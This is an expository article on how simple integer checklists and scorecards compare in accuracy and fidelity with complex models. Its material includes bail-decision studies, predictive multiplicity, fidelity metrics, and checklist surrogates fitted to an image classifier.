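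Logistic regression used all the features and unrounded weights, but it did no better than the checklists. Most of the gap between the checklists and the random forest therefore probably comes from patterns that no weighted sum can capture, rather than from missing features or rounding.

The clearest example is chess-krvk, a chess endgame dataset on which every linear model did badly. White has a king and a rook, Black has only a king, and the task is to predict from the position of each piece whether White can win. White usually fails to win only if Black can capture the rook or has no legal move. Both depend on the pieces' relative positions, so giving the rook points for its own row or column helps very little.

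Jung and colleagues also compared one card directly with one forest on the German credit records. The card's AUC was 78% and the forest's was 80%, but they tested both on only 100 applicants, so the difference could easily be chance. Anyone reading the card can also see that its title seems to conflict with its points. The title says that the card scores the risk of default, but having a guarantor adds 3 points, the most that any item can add. The points make more sense if a high total means good credit, so the title is probably reversed.

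The 2017 preprint used 22 datasets, including one on Australian credit applications that the later version leaves out. In it, Jung and colleagues reported the same two averages, 87% and 92%.

### Bail and the missing outcomes

The benchmark datasets contain the true outcome of every case, but the court records don't show how defendants given bail would have behaved if released, or how those released would have behaved if given bail. These missing outcomes affect the test of any rule that sometimes disagrees with the judges.

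Jung and colleagues began with a random sample of 200,000 cases from a large city's prosecutor and kept the 165,000 that were non-violent and had complete records. Of the 64 features, 49 described the charges and 15 described the defendant. Judges had released 69% of the defendants without bail, and 15% of those later missed a court date. Many of the defendants given bail paid it and left jail, and 9% of all those given bail missed a court date. The rate across all defendants was 13.3%.

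To estimate the rate under a new rule, Jung and colleagues used the recorded outcome wherever the rule agreed with the judge, and a model's estimate wherever it didn't:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\begin{cases} r_i & \text{if the rule and the judge agree on case } i,\\ \hat r_i & \text{if they disagree.}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if the defendant missed a court date and 0 otherwise, and $\hat r_i$ is the estimated probability of missing one under the rule's decision. They illustrate the method with five made-up defendants:

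| Rule | Judge | Recorded outcome | Estimated risk if released | Estimated risk with bail | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| release | release | came to court | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| bail | bail | missed court | 80% | 30% | 100% |
| bail | release | missed court | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| release | bail | came to court | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| release | release | came to court | 20% | 15% | 0% |

The values in the last column average 40%, which is the estimated failure rate under the rule.

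The estimates came from a lasso logistic regression fitted to a third of the cases, none of which had been used to build the rules. The regression used all the recorded features, the judge's decision and the defendant's race. Jung and colleagues had excluded race from the rules for legal reasons, but they argue that using it to evaluate the rules is acceptable and often necessary. They then applied the rules to the remaining third of the cases.

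| Policy | Released without bail | Missed a court date |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 69% | 13.3% |
| Rule in the 2020 paper | 79% | 13.0% |
| Rule in the 2017 preprint | 84% | 13.6% |

The 2020 rule would set bail for a third fewer defendants than the judges did. The preprint's rule would set bail for about half as many, but with a slightly higher failure rate.

A rule can release more people without more missed court dates because the judges' decisions didn't follow risk closely. They released young defendants with two or more past failures to appear about as often as older defendants with one. Some judges released half of their defendants, while others released more than 90%.

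### How far to trust the bail result

The method assumes that released and detained defendants with the same recorded features would have behaved the same way. But judges may notice things the records leave out. If a judge sets bail because a defendant seems unreliable in person, the model will probably underestimate that defendant's risk of missing court after release.

Jung and colleagues checked in two ways whether hidden information was distorting their estimate. They first repeated the estimate separately for each judge's cases. If hidden information mattered a lot, the estimated failure rate should have varied with how often the judge agreed with the rule. It stayed at about 12% to 14%, even for judges who agreed in nearly 80% of cases, where most outcomes were observed rather than estimated.

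They also imagined a hidden yes/no trait, such as seeming sympathetic, that doubled a defendant's odds of release and could halve or double the odds of missing court. When they varied the share of defendants with the trait from 10% to 90%, the estimated failure rate for a given rule typically moved by only half a percentage point. When they tripled the odds instead of doubling them, the estimate moved by about one point.

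Half a point is still more than the difference between 13.0% and 13.3%, so the study doesn't establish that the rule would reduce missed court dates. It better supports the larger claim that judges could release ten more defendants per hundred with about the same failure rate. But even that claim assumes judges would follow the rule, and Jung and colleagues cite evidence that judges often apply risk scores inconsistently.

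Varying each model's release threshold traced a curve of the share of defendants released against the share who would miss court. The checklist's points lay almost on the random forest's curve and close to the curve for a lasso model with all 64 features.

This match calls for caution for three reasons. Wherever a rule disagreed with the judge, its result depended on the lasso's estimate, so if the forest had found a real interaction that the lasso missed, the evaluation wouldn't have shown the benefit in those cases. The failure rate also covers every defendant, which pulls the curves together. Any two rules that each release 79% of defendants must agree on releasing at least 58% of them, and those people affect both failure rates equally. Finally, Jung and colleagues chose the lasso for the estimates because it predicted better than a forest on these data, so the forest may not have been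 the strongest model to compare against.

### Why simplifying a score may cost little

Jung and colleagues explain their results by treating simplification as noise. Suppose a full model gives each case a score. Scores for positive cases follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_p$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and scores for negative cases follow one with mean $\mu_n$ and the same variance. If we pick one case of each kind, the difference between their scores has mean $\mu_p - \mu_n$ and variance $2\sigma^2$. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

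$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_p - \mu_n}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

Now suppose the checklist's score equals the full score plus random noise, with mean zero and variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. The noise leaves the two means where they were but raises the variance to $\sigma^2 + \sigma_\epsilon^2$. If $\gamma = \sigma_\epsilon^2/\sigma^2$, the result is

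$$\text{AUC}_{\text{checklist}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right).$$

Across the benchmark, Jung and colleagues measured an average $\gamma$ of 0.22 for five-feature rules with points from −3 to 3. At that $\gamma$, replacing a full model with such a rule lowers the AUC from 90% to about 88%. To calculate this, $\Phi^{-1}(0.90)$ is 1.28. Dividing that by $\sqrt{1.22}$, or 1.10, gives 1.16, and $\Phi(1.16)$ is 0.877.

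The loss is small because noise changes the AUC only when it reverses the order of a positive and a negative case, and most such pairs have scores too far apart for that. Noise can still change the decisions on cases near the threshold. With more noise, the AUC falls further, from 90% to 85% when $\gamma$ is 0.5 and to 82% when $\gamma$ is 1. Jung and colleagues describe the AUC as "comparable" with the original for $\gamma$ up to 1, which seems generous for a drop of eight points.

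The formula doesn't explain the gap between checklists and random forests. To measure $\gamma$, Jung and colleagues took the "true" scores from a lasso logistic regression, so the noise is the difference between a checklist and another linear model. For noise alone to lower an AUC from 92% to 87%, $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.56, two and a half times the measured average. In the chess endgame, a checklist could match the linear model's scores almost perfectly and still predict badly, because the linear model also predicts badly.

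Even between linear models, the formula doesn't fit the benchmark results very well. It predicts that a checklist with an AUC of 87% and a $\gamma$ of 0.22 should come from a full model with an AUC of about 89%, but on the benchmark the two had the same AUC. This may be partly because the formula needn't hold for averages over many datasets. Fitting a model also introduces errors, and dropping a useless feature can remove some of them.

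The method of measuring the noise may also exaggerate it. In the preprint, Jung and colleagues say they return a checklist's score to the full model's scale by dividing it by $M$, but in the rounding step they had multiplied the coefficients by $M/\max|\beta|$. In the clinic's example, $M$ is 3 and the largest coefficient is 1.5, so the points are about twice the coefficients. Dividing them by 3 instead of 2 makes every score a third too small. This would produce a $\gamma$ of about 0.11 even without rounding, although rescaling every score by the same factor can't change the AUC.

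Dropping a useful feature causes the opposite error, because the lost information isn't random noise. Suppose a full model adds two equally useful features that are independent within each class, and its AUC is 90%. A checklist that drops one of them loses half of the within-class variance, so $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the formula gives an AUC of 85%. The real AUC is 82%. The dropped feature tended to be higher for positive cases, so removing it also brings the two class means closer together, while the formula assumes the distance between them stays the same.

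The formula is therefore a good explanation of why small, unsystematic changes in the weights do little harm. It is less reliable for estimating the loss from dropping features, so an evaluator should measure that loss on new cases instead.

### Comparisons with stronger models

More recent studies tend to use boosted trees as the strong baseline. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil compared their integer scorecards with XGBoost on eight UCI datasets, again by tenfold cross-validation. Points could range from −10 to 10.

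| Task | Average number of items | Card's AUC | XGBoost's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 22.2 | 88.0% | 89.4% |
| Bankruptcy | 2.9 | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Malignant breast tumour | 6.5 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| Survival after breast cancer surgery | 2.4 | 66.2% | 66.6% |
| Heart disease | 16.3 | 81.9% | 89.2% |
| Malignant mass on a mammogram | 6.5 | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Poisonous mushroom | 22.3 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
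| Spam email | 33.2 | 95.1% | 98.7% |

The gap averages 1.7 points, and about four-fifths of it comes from heart disease and spam. Several of these cards are much longer than a receptionist would want to add up, so the small average gap doesn't show that five items would be enough.

The limits of linear scores probably explain little of the gap on the heart disease data. A lasso regression, which is also linear, reached 89.7% on the same data with about 11 features, slightly above XGBoost. The integer card scored 92.6% on the patients used to build it but only 81.9% on new ones. The search seems to have overfitted because there were only 303 patients.

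Chi and Birbil also tested a card on records of 150,000 borrowers, holding back a quarter of them. With four features, it had an AUC of 84.1% for predicting serious late payment, compared with 83.9% for XGBoost. However, they had simplified the data before training any of the models. For example, they turned age into a yes/no feature and merged three counts of past late payments into one. XGBoost couldn't use the details they had removed, whereas Jung and colleagues had given the complex models the raw values. Four features can therefore be enough once the data have been simplified, but this test didn't measure whether the simplification itself reduced accuracy.

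Georgantas and Richiardi tuned XGBoost's settings for each task but kept their own method's settings fixed, which favored XGBoost. Over 50 random splits of each dataset, the AUC of their point scores was 0.3 to 2.5 points below XGBoost's on the four classification tasks, with an average gap of 1.4 points. Their scores use decimals, so rounding them to whole numbers might widen the gap.

Better items may help as much as better weights. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026), a language model proposed yes/no items for hospital checklists, including changes over time and ratios between measurements. A separate program tested each item on patient data, and every item on the finished list was worth one point. Over eight prediction tasks, these lists had a mean AUC of 71%, compared with 68% for FasterRisk and 66%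 for RiskSLIM, both of which can give items different weights. Logistic regression had 72% and a single decision tree 73%. The comparison didn't include a random forest or boosted trees, and Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues don't expect their lists to beat such models consistently.

Boosted trees are no longer always the best-performing models either. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) tested TabPFN-3, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables. It had a higher mean AUC on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets than CatBoost, another boosted-tree program and the best conventional model in the paper. A card that performs as well as boosted trees on a lending task may still perform worse than the best model available.

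## Does equal accuracy mean the same decisions?

Equal accuracy does not mean the same decisions, because two rules can be right equally often about different people. The bail comparison did not rule this out. If two rules each release 79% of defendants, each sets bail for 21%, and those could be two entirely separate groups. The rules would then disagree about 42% of all defendants, although they released the same number of people and might lead to the same number of missed court dates.

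### The range that two error rates allow

Suppose one yes/no classifier is wrong on a share $e_1$ of cases and another on a share $e_2$, and both are wrong on a share $b$. The two disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The first is wrong alone on $e_1 - b$ of the cases and the second on $e_2 - b$, so the total disagreement is

$$d = e_1 + e_2 - 2b.$$

The overlap $b$ can't be larger than the smaller error rate. Disagreement is therefore lowest when every error of the better rule is also an error of the worse one. It is highest when the rules never err on the same case, which is possible as long as the error rates add up to no more than 1. This gives

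$$|e_1 - e_2| \;\le\; d \;\le\; e_1 + e_2.$$

Two rules that each err on 13% of cases may disagree on anywhere from 0% to 26% of them. The earlier table of ten patients includes an example of each extreme. The network and checklist A were wrong about the same four patients, so they never disagreed. Checklist B was wrong about only one patient, so it could have disagreed with the network on 30% to 50% of patients. They disagreed on 50%, because the network was right about the patient checklist B got wrong.

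*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the same limits in terms of accuracy, for comparing people with image classifiers. It also gives the agreement expected if the two sets of errors are unrelated, which is $p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$ for accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$. Two unrelated rules with 87% accuracy would agree on 77.4% of cases and disagree on 22.6%, close to the maximum. The errors of real rules usually overlap more than this because some cases are hard for all of them. For example, the card and the network will both misclassify a patient with a perfect record whose car breaks down on the way to the clinic.

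The more accurate two rules are, the less they can disagree. Two rules that are each 99% accurate must agree on at least 98% of cases, so on an easy task such as spotting poisonous mushrooms, equally accurate rules make nearly the same decisions. Equal accuracy guarantees much less agreement on harder tasks. SLIM's cards and those of Jung and colleagues both averaged 86% accuracy on the benchmark datasets, so they could disagree on up to 28% of cases on average.

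The inequality guarantees only that a surrogate with 98% fidelity has accuracy within two points of the original model's. Two points may be more than the original gained from its complexity. Suppose a network is 85% accurate and a simple card fitted to the true outcomes is 84% accurate. A surrogate that matches the network on 98% of cases could still be only 83% accurate, worse than the simple card. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports similar cases among networks that predict quantities, where several surrogates matched their network closely but predicted the real outcomes less well than a linear model trained directly on the data.

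### Changed decisions that accuracy hides

The noise model from the bail study, which treats a checklist's score as the full model's score plus random noise, can show how many decisions might change. The illustrative calculation below assumes equal numbers of positive and negative cases, a full model with an AUC of 90%, and a threshold midway between the average scores of the two classes.

An AUC of 90% puts those averages $\sqrt{2} \times 1.28 = 1.81$ standard deviations apart, so each is 0.906 standard deviations from the threshold. The full model's accuracy is the share of scores on the correct side, $\Phi(0.906)$, or 81.8%. With $\gamma = 0.22$, the average that Jung and colleagues measured, noise multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{1.22} \approx 1.105$. The checklist's accuracy is then $\Phi(0.906/1.105)$, or 79.4%.

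To find how many decisions change, let $x$ be the distance of a case's full score from the threshold, counted as positive on the correct side. Noise moves that score across the threshold with probability $\Phi(-|x|/\sqrt{0.22})$. Averaging over all the scores gives

$$d = \int \phi(x - 0.906)\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{-|x|}{\sqrt{0.22}}\right)dx \approx 9.7\%,$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. For 10,000 cases, the numbers are:

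| | Checklist right | Checklist wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full model right** | 7,571 | 605 | 8,176 |
| **Full model wrong** | 369 | 1,455 | 1,824 |
| **Total** | 7,940 | 2,060 | 10,000 |

The checklist makes a different decision from the classifier in 974 cases. The classifier is right in 605 of these and the checklist in the other 369, so the checklist's accuracy is lower by only 236 cases, or 2.4 points.

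More than four-fifths of the changed decisions are close calls, where the full model's score is within half a standard deviation of the threshold. These close calls make up about 26% of all cases. The checklist matches the full model on about 69% of them and on about 98% of the rest. Changing decisions on close cases lowers accuracy very little because the full model is right on only about 61% of them. At the threshold, a case is as likely to be positive as negative, so either decision is right half the time.

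A real checklist might do better or worse than this. The measured $\gamma$ may be too high, but it measures only the gap to another linear model. A random forest that uses interactions could also disagree with a checklist on cases far from the threshold.

Jung and colleagues also compared the probabilities from their checklists with those from a lasso regression on all the features. With five features and points from −3 to 3, the two differed by about 6 percentage points on average across the 21 datasets. If the threshold is 50%, a 6-point increase reverses the decision for a patient at 47%, but no 6-point change would reverse it for a patient at 85%. We therefore can't tell from the average how many decisions would change.

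### Predictive multiplicity

Rules of the same kind, fitted to the same data, can also disagree. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use the term *predictive multiplicity* for problems on which models perform almost equally well but give conflicting predictions. Their smallest example has 100 cases and two yes/no features:

| First feature | Second feature | Cases | True outcome |
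|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 25 | negative |
| no | yes | 25 | positive |
| yes | no | 25 | positive |
| yes | yes | 25 | negative |

No weighted sum can get all four groups right, but four different ones each get three right. One of them gives a point for each feature and accepts any case with at least one point, so it gets only the last group wrong. Each of the others gets a different group wrong. All four are 75% accurate, so accuracy can't help a builder choose among them. Yet any two of them disagree on half the cases, and every case gets the wrong prediction from one of them.

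To measure the problem in real data, Marx and colleagues fit the most accurate linear classifier they could. They counted another linear classifier as a competitor if its error rate on the same data was at most one percentage point higher. They then calculated *discrepancy*, the largest share of predictions that could change if a single competitor replaced the best classifier. They also calculated *ambiguity*, the share of people who get a conflicting prediction from at least one competitor.

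Both calculations use an integer-programming solver, as SLIM does. For discrepancy, the solver looks for the competitor that disagrees with the best classifier most often. For ambiguity, it takes one person at a time and finds the most accurate linear classifier that reverses the best classifier's prediction for that person. If that classifier is accurate enough to be a competitor, the person counts as ambiguous.

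The main example uses records of 5,380 defendants that the news organisation ProPublica collected for a study of COMPAS, a commercial risk score. The task was to predict whether each person would be arrested again. The best linear classifier misclassified 32.7% of the cases used to fit it. For 44% of people, at least one competing classifier made a different prediction, and one competitor alone disagreed with the best classifier about 17% of people. On cases that Marx and colleagues had held back for testing, these two classifiers had error rates of 33.4% and 34.5% and disagreed about 15% of people.

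Across eight datasets on rearrest and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In the data on rearrest for violent crime, 72.9% of African-American defendants had ambiguous predictions, compared with 37.2% of white defendants.

These figures show how much conflict is possible, because the solver was searching for it, which someone building a checklist would not do. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties, which is closer to ordinary practice, discrepancy fell to 7% and ambiguity to 10%. But those regressions all came from similar procedures, so their agreement is weak evidence of how a five-item card would compare with a random forest. Even the 17% is far below the 66% that the two error rates would allow.

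*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports the same problem in medicine, where models with statistically indistinguishable performance gave conflicting predictions for individual patients. Higher-capacity models conflicted less because they were more accurate, as the inequality would suggest.

Two models can make the same decisions but assign very different scores. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) shows two models with AUCs of 88% and 89% that make the same yes/no decision in every case, yet one gives a certain person a risk of 9.3% and the other gives 40.0%. With a threshold of 50%, fidelity would be 100%, but a lender who used the scores to set interest rates would treat that person very differently depending on the model.

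Many rules might match the original model's accuracy, and fitting a checklist to true outcomes does not select for those that make the same decisions as the model.

### What to compare a fidelity figure with

A card may be much more informative than a rule that rejects every case, even if its fidelity is no higher. The table compares three invented rules on 1,000 cases, of which the original model accepts 50.

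| | Always "no" | Strict card | Lenient card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptances matched (of 50) | 0 | 25 | 45 |
| Rejections matched (of 950) | 950 | 925 | 905 |
| **Fidelity** | **95%** | **95%** | **95%** |
| **Balanced fidelity** | **50%** | **74%** | **93%** |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **0** | **0.47** | **0.62** |

Balanced fidelity distinguishes the three cards, but it can overstate how closely a card matches the model. The lenient card has a balanced fidelity of 93%, yet the model rejects half of the 90 cases that the card accepts. An evaluator should therefore also check what share of the card's acceptances the model accepts.

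*Cohen's kappa*, in the last row, corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated rules that accept cases as often as these two do. The strict card and the model each accept 5% of cases, so unrelated decisions would agree $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of the time. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.905)/0.095, or 0.47.

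In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa as a share of copied decisions. If two rules accept equally many cases, kappa is the share of decisions one would have to copy from the other to reach the same agreement, making the rest at random in the same proportions. A rule that copied 47% of the model's decisions and guessed the rest this way would match the strict card's 95% fidelity. This interpretation doesn't apply directly to the lenient card, which accepts more cases than the model. Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. In their simulations, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases.

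A more general approach is to choose a simple reference rule and ask how much of its disagreement the surrogate removes. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines *Target-Model Skill* as

$$\text{TMS} = 1 - \frac{D(g, f)}{D(r, f)},$$

where $f$ is the original model, $g$ the surrogate and $r$ the reference, and $D$ is the average squared difference between two sets of probabilities. A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the original, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means the surrogate is worse than the reference.

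The formula also works for decisions coded as 1 and 0, because $D$ is then the rate of disagreement. If the reference is "always no", all three rules in the table have a skill of 0, since each disagrees with the model 50 times. A card with a fidelity of 98% would have a skill of 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. The lenient card has a skill of 0 but a balanced fidelity of 93%, because balanced fidelity gives each missed acceptance 19 times as much weight as a missed rejection. Which figure is more useful depends on how much worse it is to miss an acceptance than a rejection.

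### Fidelity near the threshold

A checklist's coarse totals cause further disagreements near the threshold. Every patient with 4 points gets a phone call from the clinic, but the network may score some of those patients above its own threshold and others below it. In experiments on artificial data, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that conflicts between models that performed almost equally well were most common for cases that were both unusual and close to the decision boundary.

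Burger tested how well an overall figure describes borderline cases. He trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then chose 50 places where the network's probability was almost exactly 50%. He fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs on 3,000 random points around each place and tested it on another 4,500.

| Distance from the chosen place | Share of test points | Average squared difference | Skill |
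|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| **All** | **100%** | **0.054** | **0.74** |

The baseline was a constant probability equal to the network's average output on the fitting points. Compared with this baseline, the surrogate reduced disagreement with the network by about three-quarters overall, but by only about a quarter near the chosen point, the region it was meant to explain. Fitting the regression to the network's probabilities instead of its yes/no decisions made almost no difference. These results show that a good average can come mostly from easy cases, but they can't be used to predict how a global checklist would perform, because each surrogate was local, fitted around a single point.

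### The same card on different cases

Overall fidelity is an average of the fidelity in each region, weighted by how many test cases fall there. In the noise illustration, fidelity was 69% on the 26% of cases that were close calls and 98% on the rest, or about 90% overall. Suppose a clinic uses the same card only for patients whom staff find hard to judge, and 60% of them are close calls. If the fidelity in each region stays the same, overall fidelity falls to about 81%, even though neither the card nor the model has changed.

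Image classifiers provide a more extreme example. Tredowicz and colleagues tested an explanation of a classifier's "beagle" decisions. When they used random images, most of the rejected images were easy, and balanced fidelity was about 99%. It fell to 67% when the rejected images came from the five classes closest to "beagle" in the classifier's final layer.

Invented test cases can also distort measured fidelity. Burger added random noise to five numerical features of real census records, and about 73% of the new records were impossible, mostly because a capital gain or loss was negative. Preserving the correlations between the features didn't help. Fidelity on such records would mainly measure agreement about people who can't exist, so evaluators should describe their test cases when they report it.

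### A checklist that never saw the model

Even a surrogate that beats a constant rule may have learned little from the original model, since any two reasonably accurate rules agree on many cases because both are right. To account for this, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, compared networks trained to copy another network's outputs with controls trained only on the true labels, with the same starting weights but the data in a different order. The copies were often only slightly more like the original network than the controls were.

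Where copying made a clear difference, it raised agreement more on the cases the original got wrong than on those it got right. This is probably because a control trained on the true labels already matches most of the original's correct answers, which leaves less room for improvement there. Mason-Williams and colleagues treat this as a safety problem because the new network reproduces the old one's mistakes, but a surrogate meant to describe a model should reproduce them.

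A control for a checklist surrogate is a second checklist with the same limits on items and points, fitted to the true outcomes instead of the model's decisions. If the surrogate agrees with the model on 90% of cases and the control agrees on 88%, fitting to the model's decisions has raised agreement by only two percentage points. Comparing how often each checklist agrees with the model on the cases the model got wrong would show whether the surrogate has captured anything specific to the model.

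Retrained versions of the original model also give a baseline for judging a card's fidelity. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends generating comparable models by resampling the data and varying the settings and random seeds. If these models agree with the original on only 93% of cases, a card with 92% fidelity is almost as close to it as they are. But the evaluator still has to explain the version in use, and the 8% of cases where the card differs from that version may matter a great deal to the people concerned.

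## How often does a checklist fitted to a model agree with it?

On ordinary photographs, integer checklists fitted to an image classifier's decisions have reached a balanced fidelity of about 98%. They do much worse on photographs of things that resemble the target, where they accept more than a third of the images the classifier rejects. Both figures come from Tredowicz and colleagues, who seem to be the only researchers to have fitted integer checklists to a learned classifier's decisions and reported how often the two agree.

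A few other studies come close to measuring this agreement. Meirman and colleagues derive points from a tree model but test them only against true outcomes. Georgantas and Richiardi learn their points from data "rather than approximating them post hoc from a black-box model". Lumadjeng and colleagues measure rank fidelity, but between a simplified score and a fuller score. Researchers who extract short sets of rules from tree ensembles sometimes measure agreement with the ensemble, but their rules are not integer checklists.

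### Turning a photograph into checklist items

A checklist needs yes/no items, but a photograph is a grid of coloured pixels. Tredowicz and colleagues get their items from the classifier itself, a vision transformer. This is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares and computes a long list of numbers to describe each one. It had already learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and they left its weights unchanged.

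The classifier describes an image as 14 × 14 squares, with 768 numbers for each. To get finer detail, Tredowicz and colleagues run it on 16 slightly shifted copies of the image and interleave the results, which gives a grid of 56 × 56 = 3,136 sites. They then sort the sites into 20 groups. Each group has a *prototype*, which is also a list of 768 numbers, and a site joins the group whose prototype points in the most similar direction:

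$$k(p) = \arg\max_k \frac{c_k \cdot x_p}{\lVert c_k \rVert\, \lVert x_p \rVert},$$

where $x_p$ describes site $p$ and $c_k$ is the prototype of group $k$. All images share the same prototypes, so a group that collects dogs' ears in one photograph tends to collect them in the next. Ten of the groups can influence the decision. The other ten are there to absorb irrelevant parts of the image.

To find useful prototypes, Tredowicz and colleagues train them together with a flexible surrogate, a small neural network that takes only the maps of the ten usable groups as input and learns to reproduce the classifier's yes or no. Each group has a sign. Enlarging a positive group can only raise the surrogate's score, and enlarging a negative one can only lower it. A penalty on long boundaries keeps the groups compact. On the three classes studied most closely (beagle, school bus and valley), the penalty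 reduced the area of the usable groups from 44–67% of the image to 18–22%, with almost no effect on fidelity.

They then freeze the groups, discard the small network and fit a card in its place. If $a_k$ is the share of the 3,136 sites that belong to group $k$, the card accepts an image when

$$\sum_k p_k\, \mathbf{1}[a_k > m_k] \ge T.$$

Here $m_k$ is the area the group must exceed, $p_k$ is the number of points it earns, and $T$ is the total required. The standard card uses only positive groups.

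Tredowicz and colleagues also tried training a card directly, without the flexible surrogate. Training then got almost no signal about how to improve the groups, because a small change to a group alters its points only if its area is already close to the cut-off. The cut-offs stayed near their starting values, and the groups grew until their areas passed them. In one close-up of a beagle, the positive groups spread over the pillow. Fidelity was still 98% or more, so it barely reflected the decline in the quality of the items.

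All of these cards replace only the end of the classifier. The descriptions of the sites come from just before the network's last block of processing, so using a card on a new photograph requires running most of the classifier first. The fidelity figures therefore don't apply to a person who judges the items by eye. Volunteers who tried to predict the classifier's answers from the cards matched only 60% of them on a deliberately difficult set of photographs.

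### The beagle card

One of the beagle cards requires 6 points. The table shows this card applied to two photographs, a beagle that the classifier accepts and a black dog that it rejects.

| Group | Points | Area needed | Area in the beagle photograph | Area in the black dog photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the head | 5 | 0.64% | 5.23% | 0.03% |
| Paws and legs | 2 | 0.86% | 1.34% | 0.13% |
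| Muzzle and face | 2 | 4.82% | 4.21% | 0.19% |
| Ears | 2 | 0.67% | 4.66% | 10.84% |
| Neck and back | 2 | 1.28% | 4.62% | 1.28% |
| **Total points** | | | **11** | **4** |

The beagle earns 5 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11 points, from every group except the muzzle, which counts only in close-ups because it has to fill nearly 5% of the image. The black dog earns 2 points for its ears and 2 for its neck and back, which cover exactly the 40 sites required.

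With these points, the card accepts an image if the top of the head and at least one other group count, or if three of the other four groups count. An evaluator can check this rule without knowing anything about neural networks.

Tredowicz and colleagues chose the group names by looking at the fragments in each group, but the names can mislead. For example, hardly any of the black dog's head is in the group called "top of the head". A more accurate name would be "areas that the classifier represents much like the top of a beagle's head".

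### Agreement on ordinary images

For a broader test, Tredowicz and colleagues drew 20 ImageNet classes at random and built three cards for each from different random starting points. The cards' balanced fidelity averaged 98.4%, compared with 98.9% for the flexible surrogates. The bootstrap interval for the difference runs from 0.13 to 0.88 percentage points, so replacing a flexible surrogate with a card causes a small but real drop in fidelity. Fidelity ranged from 95.5% for frying pans to 99.8% for rapeseed, and 58 of the 60 cards used between four and six groups.

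Once they had good items from the classifier, how they chose the points mattered little. They also fitted a lasso logistic regression to yes/no items made from the same areas, cut it to six items, refitted it and rounded the weights, much as in select-regress-and-round. This also reached 98.4%.

These figures are high partly because most of the test images are easy to reject, and one well-chosen part is enough to reject nearly all of them. Cards limited to a single group still had a balanced fidelity of 97.6% on the 20 classes. Allowing up to six groups added less than one percentage point.

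As with the lenient card earlier, a high balanced fidelity can hide many false acceptances. The flexible surrogate for beagles matched 99.5% of the classifier's acceptances and 99.0% of its rejections. If the classifier accepted 100 of 100,000 photographs, the surrogate would accept nearly all of those 100 and about 1,000 that the classifier rejects. Only about 9% of the photographs accepted by the surrogate would then be ones the classifier also accepts. For school buses, Tredowicz and colleagues put this share at 18–19%. An auditor who used such a surrogate to find the photographs that the classifier calls beagles would get mostly photographs that the classifier rejects.

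### Similar classes

For harder cases, Tredowicz and colleagues used all 250 validation photographs of the five classes closest to the target in the classifier's final layer. For beagles, these were the basset, Walker hound, English foxhound, Pembroke corgi and basenji. The table shows the share of the classifier's rejections that each rule matched.

| Target | Standard card | Card with negative points | Flexible surrogate | Decision tree with six splits |
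|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random classes | 62.3% | 62.9% | 65.3% | 72.0% |
| Beagle | 15.7% | 31.3% | 33.5% | 49.4% |
| School bus | 62.9% | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.9% |

The classifier accepted only 16 of the 250 photographs of these other dogs. The standard beagle cards accepted 84% of the ones it rejected, so an evaluator who trusted such a card would wrongly conclude that the classifier can hardly tell a beagle from a basset.

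The cards fail here because the parts they count also appear on other hounds, and no item on the card subtracts points. The school-bus card has the same weakness. It gives one fire engine 4 points for its windows, 2 for dark glass and 2 for its wheels. The total of 8 is above the 5 needed, so the card accepts the fire engine, although both the classifier and the flexible surrogate reject it.

Tredowicz and colleagues therefore also fitted *two-sided* cards, on which negative groups subtract points. On one of these, an ambulance gets 1 point for bus-like wheels and 1 for dark glass but loses 5 for two negative groups, so the card rejects it. For beagles, the two-sided cards raised the share of matched rejections from 16% to 31% and balanced fidelity on ordinary images from 98.6% to 99.3%. On the 20 random classes, however, the share of matched rejections rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

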